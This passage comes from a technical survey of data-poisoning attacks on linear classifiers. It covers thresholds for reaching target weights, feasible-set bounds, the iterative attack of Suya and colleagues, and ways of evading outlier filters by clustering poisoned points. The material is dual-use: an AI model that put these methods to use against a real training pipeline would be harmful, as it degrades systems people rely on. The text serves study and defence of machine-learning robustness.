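As the target shrinks, the margins of the clean points approach zero, and so does $\langle w,g\rangle$. The constant $a$ does not change, because the attacker can restore the poisoned points' margins by moving them further out. For small weights the threshold here is about $1.8\,|w|$, so halving the target roughly halves the number of points needed. One point can move the weight only to about $-0.00056$, the same limit found earlier.

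An attacker who only wants errors should therefore aim for a short target and place the poisoned points farther away. A long target helps an attacker who needs the model to be confidently wrong, for instance because the builder ignores predictions with a probability near one half.

Lu and colleagues observe that less confident models are easier to reach by poisoning. Their example has three clean points on a line, with positive examples at $1$ and $-1$ and a negative example at 0. Logistic regression with an intercept ignores the feature and gives every input a two-thirds probability of being positive. Doubling that model's weights gives a target that makes the same predictions with a probability of four fifths. Its accuracy is unchanged, but its threshold is about 0.67. Halving the weights instead gives a target with a threshold of zero. At $\varepsilon=0.52$, their attack failed to reach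 the doubled model at every learning rate they tried, but it succeeded after they divided that target's weights by 1.1, which lowers the threshold to 0.51.

Earlier research on machine teaching had also found a gap between setting exact weights and setting only their direction. In machine teaching, a teacher writes the entire training set and wants it to be as small as possible, so the examples have to outweigh only the regulariser, not any clean points. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, studied learners that minimise the summed loss plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$. To teach an exact vector $w$, the teacher needs $\lambda\|w\|^2$ examples for an SVM and $\lambda\|w\|^2/0.278$ for logistic regression, both rounded up, where 0.278 is again $W(1/e)$. Ridge regression, which is least squares with this regulariser, needs one. With $\lambda=1$ and a vector of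 length 3, the counts are 9, 33 and 1. Liu and Zhu prove that these counts are exact by constructing sets of identical examples that attain them. To teach only the decision boundary, an SVM or logistic regression needs one example, or two if the model has an intercept.

Lu and colleagues construct a loss with $a=0$, a smooth curve that is zero at every non-negative margin. Under this loss, no poisoning fraction lets an attacker reach a model that misclassifies even one clean point. But a model with all its weights at zero gives every input a score of 0 and so has zero loss on any data set, which means that minimising the loss doesn't require learning anything. Lu and colleagues also show that a differentiable margin loss that slopes downwards at zero, as a usable one should, always has $a<0$. Harmful targets then have finite thresholds, which fall towards zero as the targets shrink.

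### Tests of the threshold on small data sets

To test the theory, Lu and colleagues used an attack they call Gradient Canceling. It fixes a target $w$, takes a random sample of clean points, and adjusts their features, but not their labels, to make the total gradient at $w$ as small as possible. If the attack cannot bring the total gradient close to zero, it cannot reach the target. They then retrained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data.

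The simplest test used the logical OR function. Its four input combinations, each repeated 50 times with a little noise, gave 200 training points, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. The targets were a grid of two-dimensional weight vectors, all with zero accuracy. Lu and colleagues computed the threshold $\tau$ for each target and ran the attack at a range of poisoning fractions $\varepsilon$. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0% exactly when $\varepsilon$ was at least $\tau$.

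The "not otherwise" holds for an attack aimed at a fixed target. An attacker who only wants to ruin this classifier can do so with a fraction below $\tau$, by aiming for a shorter vector in the same direction, which has a lower threshold and the same accuracy of zero. The experiment confirms the formula for reaching particular weights, as Lu and colleagues designed it to do.

Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 synthetic points with ten features and on MNIST 1–7, which involves telling handwritten 1s from 7s. They also overwrote the model's weights directly with the target, without using poisoned data. On the ten-feature data, the attack lowered accuracy by about as much as overwriting did once $\varepsilon$ had passed $\tau$. On both data sets, the length of the remaining gradient fell as $\varepsilon$ approached and passed the threshold. The match became looser as the number of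 features grew. They attribute this mostly to the attack, because searching for poisoned points is harder in more dimensions. That is plausible, because the proof guarantees that suitable points exist above $\tau$ but not that gradient descent will find them.

The successful attacks just above the threshold $\tau$ show that an ordinary optimiser can come close to the theoretical minimum on small problems. The tests below $\tau$ are less informative, because the proof already rules out success there. A successful attack below $\tau$ would have revealed an error in the proof or the code.

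### More than two classes

With $c$ classes, a linear model has one weight vector per class, and the usual loss is cross-entropy, which reduces to the logistic loss when $c=2$. The argument is the same, with the inner product now taken over all the weights at once. Lu and colleagues show that the lowest possible contribution of a poisoned point is $-W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)$, so that

$$\tau(c)=\max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g\rangle}{W\!\left(\frac{c-1}{e}\right)},\,0\right\}.$$

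The denominator is 0.278 for two classes, about 1.10 for ten and about 3.15 for 200. It grows because the small probabilities of the rival classes add up, even when the poisoned point's own class leads each one by a wide margin. With more rivals, the point therefore keeps a larger gradient as the target model fits it better. One poisoned point can offset about four times as much with ten classes as with two, and about eleven times as much with 200.

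This version of the threshold is necessary but not sufficient, because the full condition for $c$ classes involves a $c\times c$ matrix, which the inner product reduces to one number. Some targets may therefore need a larger fraction than $\tau(c)$.

In experiments with more than two classes, Lu and colleagues report the two-class value $\tau(2)$ instead, because they found it a better guide to when their attack worked. In these experiments, $\tau(2)$ is therefore a rule of thumb, not a proved limit. For logistic regression on all ten MNIST digits, their main target has $\tau(2)=1.15$, while the proof requires a fraction of only about 0.29.

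One of their other targets shows why the distinction matters. Its weights came from an earlier attack by the same researchers that used as many poisoned points as clean ones ($\varepsilon = 1$). Its two-class threshold is 2.33, so the attack could not have produced those weights unless its model was still some way from a true minimum of the training loss. The ten-class threshold is about 0.59, which is below 1 and therefore consistent with the attack. This target's threshold is twice as high as the main target's, but it lowers accuracy by only 9 percentage points, compared with 71, so a higher threshold does not imply a more damaging model.

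The results for the main target also show how much damage an attacker can do without reaching it. The clean model had an accuracy of 92.35%. Lu and colleagues ran the attack against the main target and against a copy with halved weights, which has the same accuracy as the main target.

| Poisoning fraction | Accuracy lost, original target ($\tau(2)=1.15$) | Accuracy lost, halved target ($\tau(2)=0.54$) |
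|---|---|---|
| 3% | 22.97 points | 44.11 points |
| 10% | 63.83 points | 67.22 points |
| 100% | 67.01 points | 79.55 points |

Overwriting the weights with the target lowers accuracy by 70.87 points. A poisoning fraction of 10%, about a third of the proved minimum for reaching the target, caused 90% of that drop. At a fraction of 3%, halving the target nearly doubled the drop. At 100%, the drop exceeded the one from the target itself, so training must have ended at a different and worse model. An attacker who wants errors can use the target as a direction in which to push the weights, and can do nearly as much damage without reaching it.

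### Losses with a ceiling

The hinge, logistic and squared losses grow without limit as a point's margin falls, which is how a distant point gets its influence. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so a single point can add at most 1. In the running example, a negative weight makes 1,000 errors on the clean points and a positive weight makes $m$ errors on the poisoned ones. Training therefore gives a negative weight only if $m$ exceeds 1,000. The distance $X$ doesn't affect these counts, so moving the poisoned points further out doesn't help the attacker.

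The same reasoning gives a general bound. If the best available model makes $E$ errors on the clean training points, it makes at most $E+m$ on the clean and poisoned points together. A model that minimises the 0–1 loss on the combined data makes no more than that, so it makes at most $E+m$ errors on the clean points. Poisoning therefore raises the clean error rate by at most $m/n$. Koh and colleagues write this bound equivalently as $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the whole training set.

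With 1,000 clean points, 30 poisoned ones could thus cause at most 30 extra errors, wherever the attacker put them, whereas one distant point caused 1,000 errors under the logistic loss. The bound covers only errors on the clean training points, and errors on new data could rise by more if the model generalises poorly.

The 0–1 loss is hard to train on because it is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gives no direction for moving the weights. Even minimising it approximately is computationally hard in the worst case, though Koh and colleagues say this may not apply in practice. They suggest a smooth loss with a ceiling as a possible compromise, but warn that such a loss cannot be convex and that an attacker could try to push training into a bad local minimum.

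In the running example, a single poisoned point can trap gradient descent at a bad solution. Let the loss be $1/(1+e^t)$, which never exceeds 1, and add one poisoned point at $X=2{,}000$. At $w=0$ the total slope is $(-1000+2000)/4=250$, so gradient descent that starts there with small steps moves to negative weights. It stops at about $-0.00088$, where the total loss is about 500 and the model misclassifies every clean point. A large positive weight would reduce the total loss to about 1, but the loss first rises by slightly less than 0.3 on the way there, and small downhill steps cannot cross that rise. Larger steps or a different starting weight could avoid the trap.

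Even perfect minimisation would not give this smooth loss the full protection of the 0–1 loss. A clean point with a margin just below zero adds only about 0.5 to the loss instead of 1, so a tiny negative weight has a loss of about 500 on the clean data. If the poisoned points are distant enough, an attacker needs only a little over 500 of them to make that weight the best solution, compared with 1,001 under the 0–1 loss.

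## How a feasible set raises the number of points needed

In the running example, one poisoned point beyond a distance of 1,000 makes the classifier wrong about every clean point. If no input can lie further out than the clean data, the attacker needs at least 1,001 points for the same result. Almost every real attacker faces some limit on where they can place points, and how many extra points they need depends on the kind of limit and on what they want the model to do.

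### What restricts the attacker

The simplest limits come from the format of the data. A pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1, and an email contains each word a whole number of times. The Adult dataset contains census records used to predict whether someone has a high income. Suya and colleagues note that 53 of its 57 features are binary and subject to further constraints, which leaves an attacker little to adjust.

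Other features have no natural range. Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs, represents each image by 2,048 numbers taken from a pretrained neural network. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) limited each feature to the range between its smallest and largest values in the training and test data. They did the same for Enron, a set of emails used to train spam filters. These limits still allow points that are extreme in every feature at once. A poisoned Enron email could contain every word at its highest count in the data, which no real email would.

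The attacker may also control only the features or only the labels. In a clean-label attack, the attacker chooses the features, but a trusted labeller assigns the label. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker can change only labels, so the features must be those of existing examples.

A limit can also apply to the poisoned points as a group. Lu and colleagues give the example of requiring the poison distribution to stay within a set distance of the clean distribution. An outlier filter also limits where the attacker can usefully place points, since a point that the filter removes doesn't help the attacker.

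A model with an intercept behaves like a model with one extra feature that equals 1 for every input. The attacker can't change that feature, even when all the real features are unconstrained.

### A minimum count from the largest gradient

We can turn any of these limits into a minimum number of points with the zero-gradient condition. Leave out the regulariser, which would only replace $\bar g_{\text{clean}}$ with $\bar g_{\text{clean}}+\lambda w$. At the target model $w$, the poisoned gradients have to add up to $-n\,\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w)$. Let $G(w)$ be the length of the largest gradient that any feasible point has at $w$. The sum of $m$ such gradients is at most $m\,G(w)$ long, so

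$$m\;\ge\;\frac{n\,\lVert\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rVert}{G(w)} .$$

Under the hinge and logistic losses, a point's gradient is never longer than its feature vector, so $G(w)\le R$ if feature vectors are limited to length $R$.

In the running example, the hinge gradients of the clean points add up to $-1{,}000$ at any negative weight, and a point within distance $R$ contributes at most $R$. The attacker therefore needs more than $1{,}000/R$ points to reverse the classifier. One point is enough if $R$ exceeds 1,000, but the attacker needs over 100 at $R=10$ and over 1,000 at $R=1$. With exactly $1{,}000/R$ points, the loss is flat around zero, and training could end on either side. The logistic loss gives the same numbers, because at a negative weight every clean gradient is larger than $\tfrac12$ in magnitude, while no poisoned gradient in the opposite direction reaches $R/2$.

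These are the same counts found earlier for poison placed at a single distance, but now they are minimums, because no other arrangement within the limit needs fewer points. They grow in proportion to the amount of clean data, as any count does when gradients are bounded.

The limit raises the number of points needed more for some targets than for others. The next table shows how many points produce a given weight exactly under the logistic loss.

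| Target $w$ | No limit | $\lvert x\rvert\le 10$ | $\lvert x\rvert\le 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 2,626 | 2,626 | 2,719 |
| $-0.1$ | 189 | 196 | 1,106 |
| $-0.001$ | 2 | 101 | 1,002 |
| $-0.0005$ | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |

For the target $-1$, the limit hardly matters, because the best place for the poison was only 1.28 from the origin. Short targets need far more points than before. Without the limit, an attacker could use fewer points by aiming for a tiny negative weight and placing the poison far from the origin, but a feasible set doesn't allow points that far out. With $|x|\le1$, every target that reverses the classifier needs at least 1,001 points.

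In regression, a feasible set must limit the responses as well as the features to raise the number of points needed. With $|x|\le1$ but an unbounded response, the single point $x=1$, $y=-2001$ still produces $w=-1$. If responses must also stay between $-Y$ and $Y$, each poisoned point's gradient towards negative weights is at most $RY$ once the weight is negative, so the attacker needs more than $1{,}000/(RY)$ points to make the weight negative.

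### Gradients that point the wrong way

The bound above uses only the length of the gradients, so it can be far too low when feasible points cannot move the model in the direction the attacker needs. Suppose a trusted labeller in the running example gives every positive $x$ the label $+1$ and every negative $x$ the label $-1$. The product of label and feature is then positive for every feasible point. Under the hinge and logistic losses, such points push the weight upwards, so no number of them can make it negative.

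To account for direction, take the inner product of the zero-gradient condition with any vector $u$ for which $\langle u,\bar g_{\text{clean}}\rangle$ is positive. The same reasoning gives

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{n\,\langle u,\bar g_{\text{clean}}(w)\rangle}{\max_{\text{feasible}}\;-\langle u,g(x,y)\rangle},$$

where $g(x,y)$ is the gradient of a single poisoned point at $w$. If no feasible point makes the denominator positive, the target is out of reach. Setting $u=w$ gives the reachability threshold from the previous section, with the minimum now taken over feasible points only.

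Setting $u$ along the intercept shows what the constant coordinate does. In the previous section's example with two positive points and one negative, halving the clean model's weights gave a target with a threshold of zero. Lu and colleagues reach that target with very little poison by moving the poisoned points far out along the constant coordinate, but a genuine intercept fixes that coordinate at 1.

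With that coordinate fixed, every input has a score of about 0.35 under the halved model, regardless of its feature. The three clean points have a total gradient of $-0.243$ along the intercept, and a poisoned point with label $-1$ contributes $+0.586$. The attacker therefore needs 0.414 poisoned points for every three clean ones, or about 14% of the number of clean points instead of almost none. With 1,000 copies of each clean point, that is 415 poisoned points. Moving the poisoned points further away does not reduce this number, because the target model ignores the feature.

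### A lower bound from comparing two models

Suya and colleagues derived a minimum count without using gradients. Training can only produce the target $w^*$ if no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and poisoned points together. So pick any other model $v$ and check how much poison it takes to make $v$ worse than the target. Without the terms for the regulariser, their bound is

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{L_{\text{clean}}(w^*)-L_{\text{clean}}(v)}{\max_{\text{feasible }(x,y)}\big[\ell(v;x,y)-\ell(w^*;x,y)\big]},$$

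where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the summed loss on the clean points.

The numerator is how much lower the loss of $v$ is than the target's on the clean data, and the poison has to make up this difference. The denominator is the most that one feasible point can contribute by having a higher loss under $v$ than under the target. If $m$ times the denominator is less than the numerator, $v$ still has the lower total loss and training will not end at the target. This holds for every $v$, so the attacker needs at least as many points as the highest of the resulting bounds.

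The feasible set appears only in the denominator. Enlarging it can increase the largest loss difference and so lower the bound, but does not change the clean deficit.

In the running example with the hinge loss, the target $w^*=-1$ and the limit $|x|\le10$, the clean loss is 2,000 at the target and zero at $v=1$. The best poisoned point for this comparison lies at distance 10 with the wrong label. Its loss is 11 under $v=1$ and zero under the target, so the attacker needs at least $2000/11$ points, which rounds up to 182. Comparing with $v=0$ gives a much stronger bound. The clean deficit is only 1,000, but every point has a loss of exactly 1 under $v=0$, so no point can contribute more than 1 and the attacker needs at least 1,000 points. Widening the limit to 100 lowers the first bound to 20 and leaves the second at 1,000.

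The strength of the bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of $v$. When the loss is convex, moving $v$ in a straight line towards the target never weakens the bound, because the largest loss difference shrinks by at least as large a proportion as the clean deficit. When $v$ is right next to the target, both quantities are proportional to slopes, so for a smooth loss the formula becomes the gradient bound with $u$ pointing from $v$ to $w^*$.

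The lower bound is reliable only if the maximum loss difference in its denominator is computed correctly. For an SVM, the difference between two hinge losses is piecewise linear, and standard solvers can find its true maximum. For logistic regression, they may find only a local maximum, which would make the denominator too small and the claimed minimum number of points too high. Suya and colleagues therefore report lower bounds only for SVMs.

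### An attack to set against the bound

The same loss difference also tells an attacker which point to add next. The attack by Suya and colleagues repeats the following steps:

- train a model on the clean data and the poison collected so far;
- find the feasible point with the largest difference between its loss under this model and its loss under the target;
- add that point to the poison.

The attack stops when the largest difference between a feasible input's loss under the trained model and its loss under the target model falls below a chosen tolerance. The attacker therefore does not have to decide in advance how many points to use.

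In the running example with $|x|\le10$, the hinge loss and the target $-1$, the attack starts from $w=1$ and adds wrongly labelled points at distance 10. After about 100 of them, the weight drops to $-0.1$ and the classifier is wrong about every clean point, so later points can't reduce its accuracy further. Points at distance 10 now have zero loss under both the current and the target model, so adding more of them would not help. The largest loss difference is now at distance 1, and the attack needs about 1,000 points there to bring the weight to $-1$. The total is about 1,100, against a lower bound of 1,000.

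Suya and colleagues prove that the attack gets arbitrarily close to the target as it adds points. They treat it as an online learning problem, in which a learner picks a model, suffers a loss on a new example and picks again. A learner that always chooses the model with the lowest total loss so far is said to follow the leader, and retraining after each poisoned point does exactly this. For a convex loss with bounded slope and a strongly convex regulariser, known results limit how much more loss such a learner accumulates than the best fixed model. After $T$ points this excess is of order $\log T$. At least one of the models trained along the way is therefore within a distance of the target of order

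$$\frac{\log T+L_{\text{clean}}(w^*)-L_{\text{clean}}(w_{\text{clean}})}{T},$$

where $w_{\text{clean}}$ is the model trained on clean data alone and the distance is the largest loss difference. (Terms for the regulariser are again left out.)

The guarantee covers only attainable targets, meaning those that training on some set of feasible points could produce. With a trusted labeller in the running example, $w=-1$ is not attainable, so the attack would never reach it.

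In the experiments, the attacker tried to produce an SVM with a given error rate or, on the Adult dataset, one that classified an entire cluster of low-income people as high-income.

| Data set and goal | Clean points | Poisoned points used | Lower bound | Points used / clean points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, one cluster misclassified | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 11.9% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 | 13.4% |
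| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 13,007 | 6,192 | 4,904 | 47.6% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 | 9.4% |

The lower bounds apply to the models the attack produced, which differ slightly from the intended targets. On Adult, the attack used 12% more points than the lower bound, so no attack could produce that model with many fewer points. On Dogfish, it used about twice the lower bound.

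Suya and colleagues call an attacker unconstrained if the poisoned points can be any valid inputs. On MNIST they required pixel values between 0 and 1, and on Adult the binary features already restrict the inputs. The counts for these two data sets are therefore for attackers with a feasible set. On Dogfish the experimenter chooses any limit, and the counts could change with that choice.

The gaps in the table could come from an inefficient attack or a weak bound. To compute the bound, Suya and colleagues used the models trained during the attack as the comparison models $v$. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the best bound came from a model about halfway through the attack, and later models did not improve it. Suya and colleagues suggest that the bound may already be tight and the attack may use more points than it needs. But moving any of those comparison models towards the target would not have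 lowered the bound and might have raised it, so the true minimum may be closer to the number of points the attack used.

### The target matters as well as the limit

A lower bound applies to one target model, and other models with the same error rate may take fewer poisoned points to reach. Suya and colleagues first made their targets by flipping the labels of clean points with high loss, adding copies of these to the clean data and training on the result. They later improved the method by updating the model used to find high-loss points. The new targets had similar error rates but lower loss on the clean data, which reduces the numerator of the bound. For the SVM with 15% error on MNIST 1–7, the number of points needed to get equally close to the target fell from 6,762 to 3,206. With the same feasible set, the model in the table above needs at least 4,904.

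An attacker who can only flip labels needs even more points. On MNIST 1–7, a label-flipping attack needed 6,510 points for an error rate of 5% and 10,825 for 15%, compared with 1,737 and 6,192 when the attacker chose the pixels. Part of the difference may be due to how the points were chosen, since the label-flipping attack used a simpler method that was not optimised in the same way.

On the Adult dataset, choosing the features helped less. With about 1,200 points, the optimised attack made the SVM misclassify every member of each targeted cluster. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen cluster members, with the same number of points, left the SVM with accuracies of 2.8%, 15.5% and 31.4% on three clusters. Suya and colleagues attribute this partly to the binary features, which leave little to optimise, and partly to the similarity between members of a small cluster, which means that a mislabelled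 member strongly affects the rest.

### The same attack with and without valid pixels

Lu and colleagues measured the effect of a feasible set more directly. They ran their Gradient Canceling attack on all ten MNIST digits and then clipped the poisoned images to the range of the clean training data. The table shows how many percentage points of test accuracy the model lost with and without clipping.

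| Model | Poisoning fraction | Unclipped poison | Clipped poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.8 | 11.3 |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 63.8 | 26.8 |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 67.0 | 29.0 |
| Fully connected network | 3% | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Fully connected network | 10% | 9.8 | 5.1 |
| Fully connected network | 100% | 12.1 | 6.5 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.6 | 5.9 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.1 | 12.5 |
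| Convolutional network | 100% | 23.8 | 13.3 |

(For logistic regression at 3%, the paper gives the unclipped loss as 22.79 points here and as 22.97 in the results quoted earlier.)

Clipping cut the damage by 38% to 58%. Its effect on the number of points needed was larger. Against logistic regression, clipped poison at a fraction of 10% did only slightly more harm than unclipped poison at 3%. Adding as many clipped points as there were clean ones still did less than half the harm of unclipped poison at 10%. None of the quantities tested let an attacker restricted to valid images make up for the distance lost to clipping.

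This probably overstates how much the pixel limits hinder a careful attacker. Lu and colleagues describe the restricted version as "GC with clipped output", which suggests that they optimised the images freely and clipped them afterwards. Clipping changes the poisoned points' gradients, so they no longer cancel those of the clean data. Their algorithm can also bring the points back into the feasible set after every step. An attack run that way, or one aimed at a target chosen with the pixel limits in mind, might lose less of its effect.

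### Why some data sets are easier to poison

Even when every poisoned point must be a valid input, the same fraction of poisoned points does very different amounts of damage on different data sets. Suya and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on linear models at a poisoning fraction of 3%, with no defence. The attacks mostly did about equally well on any one data set, but the best attack on Enron did more than ten times as much damage as the best on MNIST 1–7.

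To explain this, they project everything onto the weight vector $w_c$ of the clean model, which reduces each input to its score apart from the intercept. Three quantities then describe the task:

$$\text{Sep}=\big|\,\mathbb E_{-}[w_c^\top x]-\mathbb E_{+}[w_c^\top x]\,\big|,\qquad \text{Size}=\max_{\text{feasible}}w_c^\top x-\min_{\text{feasible}}w_c^\top x,$$

and SD, the standard deviation of the scores within a class, pooled over both classes. Sep is the distance between the two class means. Size is the width of the feasible set in the direction that the clean model uses. Since rescaling the weights changes all three equally, Suya and colleagues compare data sets by the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

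In the running example with $|x|\le R$ and $w_c=1$, Sep is 2, Size is $2R$ and SD is zero. Sep/Size is therefore $1/R$, exactly the poisoning fraction the attacker must exceed to reverse the classifier.

Suya and colleagues solved a one-dimensional case in which the classes have some spread, as real classes do. The two classes are equally common and follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Inputs must lie between $-u$ and $u$, and the classifier has a weight of $1$ or $-1$ and any intercept. They prove that an optimal attack puts all its points at the two ends of the range, with the wrong labels. With enough poison, the weight changes sign and the model misclassifies most inputs. Otherwise the attack can only shift the decision boundary, and the damage depends on how many clean points lie close to it.

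Under their condition for the sign change, with $u=10$ and class means at $1$ and $-1$, the attacker needs a fraction of 18.2% if the classes have almost no spread, and 14.6% if $\sigma=1$. Moving the means to $0.5$ and $-0.5$, with $\sigma=1$, reduces it to 7.6%. The running example, which has its classes at $1$ and $-1$ with no spread, needs only a little over 10% at the same limit. This is because its weight can shrink towards zero before it changes sign, while the weight here has to jump from $1$ to $-1$.

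For data of any shape and dimension, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the damage. The poisoned model has the lowest loss on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, so its loss there cannot exceed the clean model's. For the hinge loss, this limits the error rate after poisoning to

$$\bar L_{\text{clean}}(w_c)+\varepsilon\,(1+\text{Size}),$$

where $\bar L_{\text{clean}}$ is the average clean loss. Well-separated classes with little spread make the first term small, and a narrow feasible set makes the second term small. But the limit is loose. In the running example with $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=3\%$ it allows an error rate of 9%, when in fact 3% of poison causes no errors at all.

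The measured ratios mostly agree with the theory. The results below are for SVMs at a poisoning fraction of 3%.

| Data set | Error before poisoning | Rise in error | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
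| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The error rate before poisoning is a poor predictor of how much poisoning will raise it. Adult has by far the highest initial error, yet poisoning adds little to it. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the clean model's decision boundary, the initial error fell to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33.1 percentage points.

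Adult fits the pattern only because the ratios in the table leave out test points that the clean model already misclassifies. Including them lowers Adult's Sep/SD from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. One reason to leave them out is that only a correctly classified point can become a new error, but the explanation still depends on this choice for one of only six data sets.

The Dogfish figure also calls for caution, because the attacker knew the test data and, with so few examples and so many features, could tailor the poison to the test examples. At a poisoning fraction of 3%, the best attacks raised the error to 31.8% on the test examples but only to 6.5% on the training examples. Suya and colleagues therefore took both sets into account for Dogfish.

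The strongest evidence for the role of the feasible set comes from an experiment by Suya and colleagues that varied only that set. They left the clean MNIST 1–7 images unchanged and let the poisoned pixels range from 0 to $c$ instead of 0 to 1.

| Allowed pixel values | Rise in error at $\varepsilon=3\%$ | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2.4 points | 0.23 |
| 0 to 2 | 3.6 points | 0.12 |
| 0 to 5 | 7.8 points | 0.05 |
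| 0 to 10 | 15.6 points | 0.02 |

With pixels kept to their ordinary range, a poisoning fraction of 10% raised the error by 7.7 percentage points. Making the range five times as wide therefore helped the attacker about as much as more than tripling the number of poisoned points.

The effect of changing the clean data is harder to isolate. Suya and colleagues replaced images far from the decision boundary with copies of images close to it, which increased the damage from 2.4 to 8.1 percentage points. This lowered Sep/SD from 6.25 to 4.55, but it also lowered Sep/Size from 0.23 to 0.12. When they instead widened the pixel range until Sep/Size reached 0.12, without changing Sep/SD, the damage was only 3.6 percentage points. The rest of the increase presumably comes from the extra images near the boundary. They describe their overall results as a correlation and only suspect that these properties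 cause the differences.

These results come from known attacks, so the data sets that look robust may only be robust to the attacks tried so far. If the feasible set contains the clean data, an attacker can add extra points in the same proportions as the existing mixture without changing the model, so an optimal attack never does less harm with more points. On Enron, several of the tested attacks did less harm with more points, which means they were not optimal. For MNIST 1–7 at 3%, the best attack reached an error rate of 3.6%, while the approximate upper limit is 20.1%. For Dogfish, the figures are 8.7% and 34.9%.

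A model's builder can change these ratios by changing the features the model uses. In one test, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks at different stages of training. Features from better-trained networks had higher values of both ratios, and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was $-0.98$. When the networks were trained without any examples of trucks or ships, the correlations weakened to $-0.66$ for Sep/SD and $-0.90$ for Sep/Size.

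Filtering the training data narrows the feasible set. On Dogfish with 3% poisoning, two outlier filters raised Sep/Size from 0.05 to 0.12 and cut the increase in error from 7.9 percentage points to at most 4.3. On Enron, the filters brought Sep/Size to almost the same value, 0.11, but poisoning still raised the error by 25.6 percentage points, because Enron's classes overlap so much that even points inside the narrower set do great harm.

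## Attacks that pass outlier filters, and how many different points they use

An outlier filter learns what is normal from training data that already include the poison, whereas an image's format fixes the range of its pixels in advance. An attacker can therefore look for poisoned points that the filter will score as normal. Koh and colleagues built three attacks on this principle and tested them against five common filters.

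### Five filters and their feasible sets

Each filter scores every training point by how unusual it is, then removes the highest-scoring 5% in each class. The builder trains on the rest. The inputs that score below the cut-off form the filter's feasible set. In the table, $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of the training points with label $y$, including any poisoned ones.

| Filter | Score of a point $(x,y)$ | Feasible set for one class |
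|---|---|---|
| Distance to class centre | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ | a ball around the centre |
| Slab | $\lvert(\mu_{+}-\mu_{-})^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ | the space between two parallel planes |
| Loss | loss under a model trained on all the data, unfiltered | all inputs above a certain margin |
| SVD | length of the part of $x$ that lies outside the data's main directions | all inputs close to a low-dimensional subspace |
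| Nearest neighbour | distance to the fifth-nearest training point | all inputs with at least five points close by |

The distance filter treats all directions equally, while the slab filter, from Steinhardt and colleagues, measures only along the line between the two class centres. For a linear model, the loss filter is similar to the slab filter, but its direction comes from training. The SVD filter uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the data extend furthest. It uses the fewest directions that leave out no more than about 5% of the data's total squared length.

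In the experiments, the attacker adds 3% poison, so a filter that removes 5% of each class could catch most or all of it. How much it catches depends on how the poisoned points rank against the clean ones.

### Clustered points

Suppose the running example has 500 clean points in each class, and the attacker adds 30 copies of the point $x=40$ with label $-1$. The copies' combined pull is $30\times40=1{,}200$, which exceeds the clean points' 1,000, so the classifier flips if there is no filter.

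The nearest-neighbour filter cannot stop this attack. Each copy has 29 others at distance zero, so its score is zero, the same as every clean point's. A single point at $x=1{,}001$ would also flip the classifier, but its nearest neighbours are 1,000 away, so the filter would remove it.

The loss filter does no better. Under the hinge loss, training on all the data gives $w=-0.025$. At that weight the poisoned points have zero loss and every clean point has a loss of 1.025, so the filter discards clean points. With only 20 copies, the weight would stay at 1, each copy would have a loss of 41, and the filter would remove them all. At least in this example, the loss filter works only against attacks that would have failed anyway. Koh and colleagues note that poisoned points in general need not have a high loss under the poisoned model, and that clustering them helps keep their loss low because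 a model that fits one copy fits them all.

A cluster can also change which directions the SVD filter counts as normal. If the running example had a second feature that was zero in every clean point, an attacker could add 30 copies of the point $(0,\,1.5)$. The copies would account for 6.3% of the data's total squared length, so the filter would have to include their direction, and every point would then score zero. A single copy would account for only 0.2%, so the filter would leave its direction out, give it a score of 1.5 and remove it.

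The distance filter removes at least 26 of the 30 copies at $x=40$, even though they are clustered. The copies move the centre of their class from $-1$ to about 1.3, but they are still 38.7 away from it, while the clean points are only 2.3 away. The few copies that remain are far too weak to flip the classifier. The slab filter gives the same result because there is only one direction to measure along.

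### Staying inside the distance and slab limits

The distance and slab filters depend on the data only through the class centres, which a small amount of poison inside the limits can hardly move. This makes the filters harder to manipulate, but it also makes their limits easy to predict. Koh and colleagues compute the limits and then search for the most damaging points that satisfy them:

$$\max_{\text{poison}}\; L_{\text{test}}(\hat w)\quad\text{subject to every poisoned point lying in the feasible set,}$$

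where $\hat w$ is the model that training on the clean and poisoned data produces. They simplify the problem by assuming that the filter removes no clean points and by maximising the average hinge loss instead of the error rate.

The limits shift a little whenever the poison changes, so the attacker can either compute them once from the clean data or recompute them after every step. Recomputing helped little at a poisoning fraction of 3%. On the Enron emails, it raised the error one attack caused from 18.3% to between 21% and 23%. Recomputing matters more when there is enough poison to rotate the line between the class centres. On MNIST 1–7 with a fraction of 30%, the same attack raised the error by 1.1 percentage points with fixed limits and by 7.5 with recomputed ones.

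### Why two different points are enough

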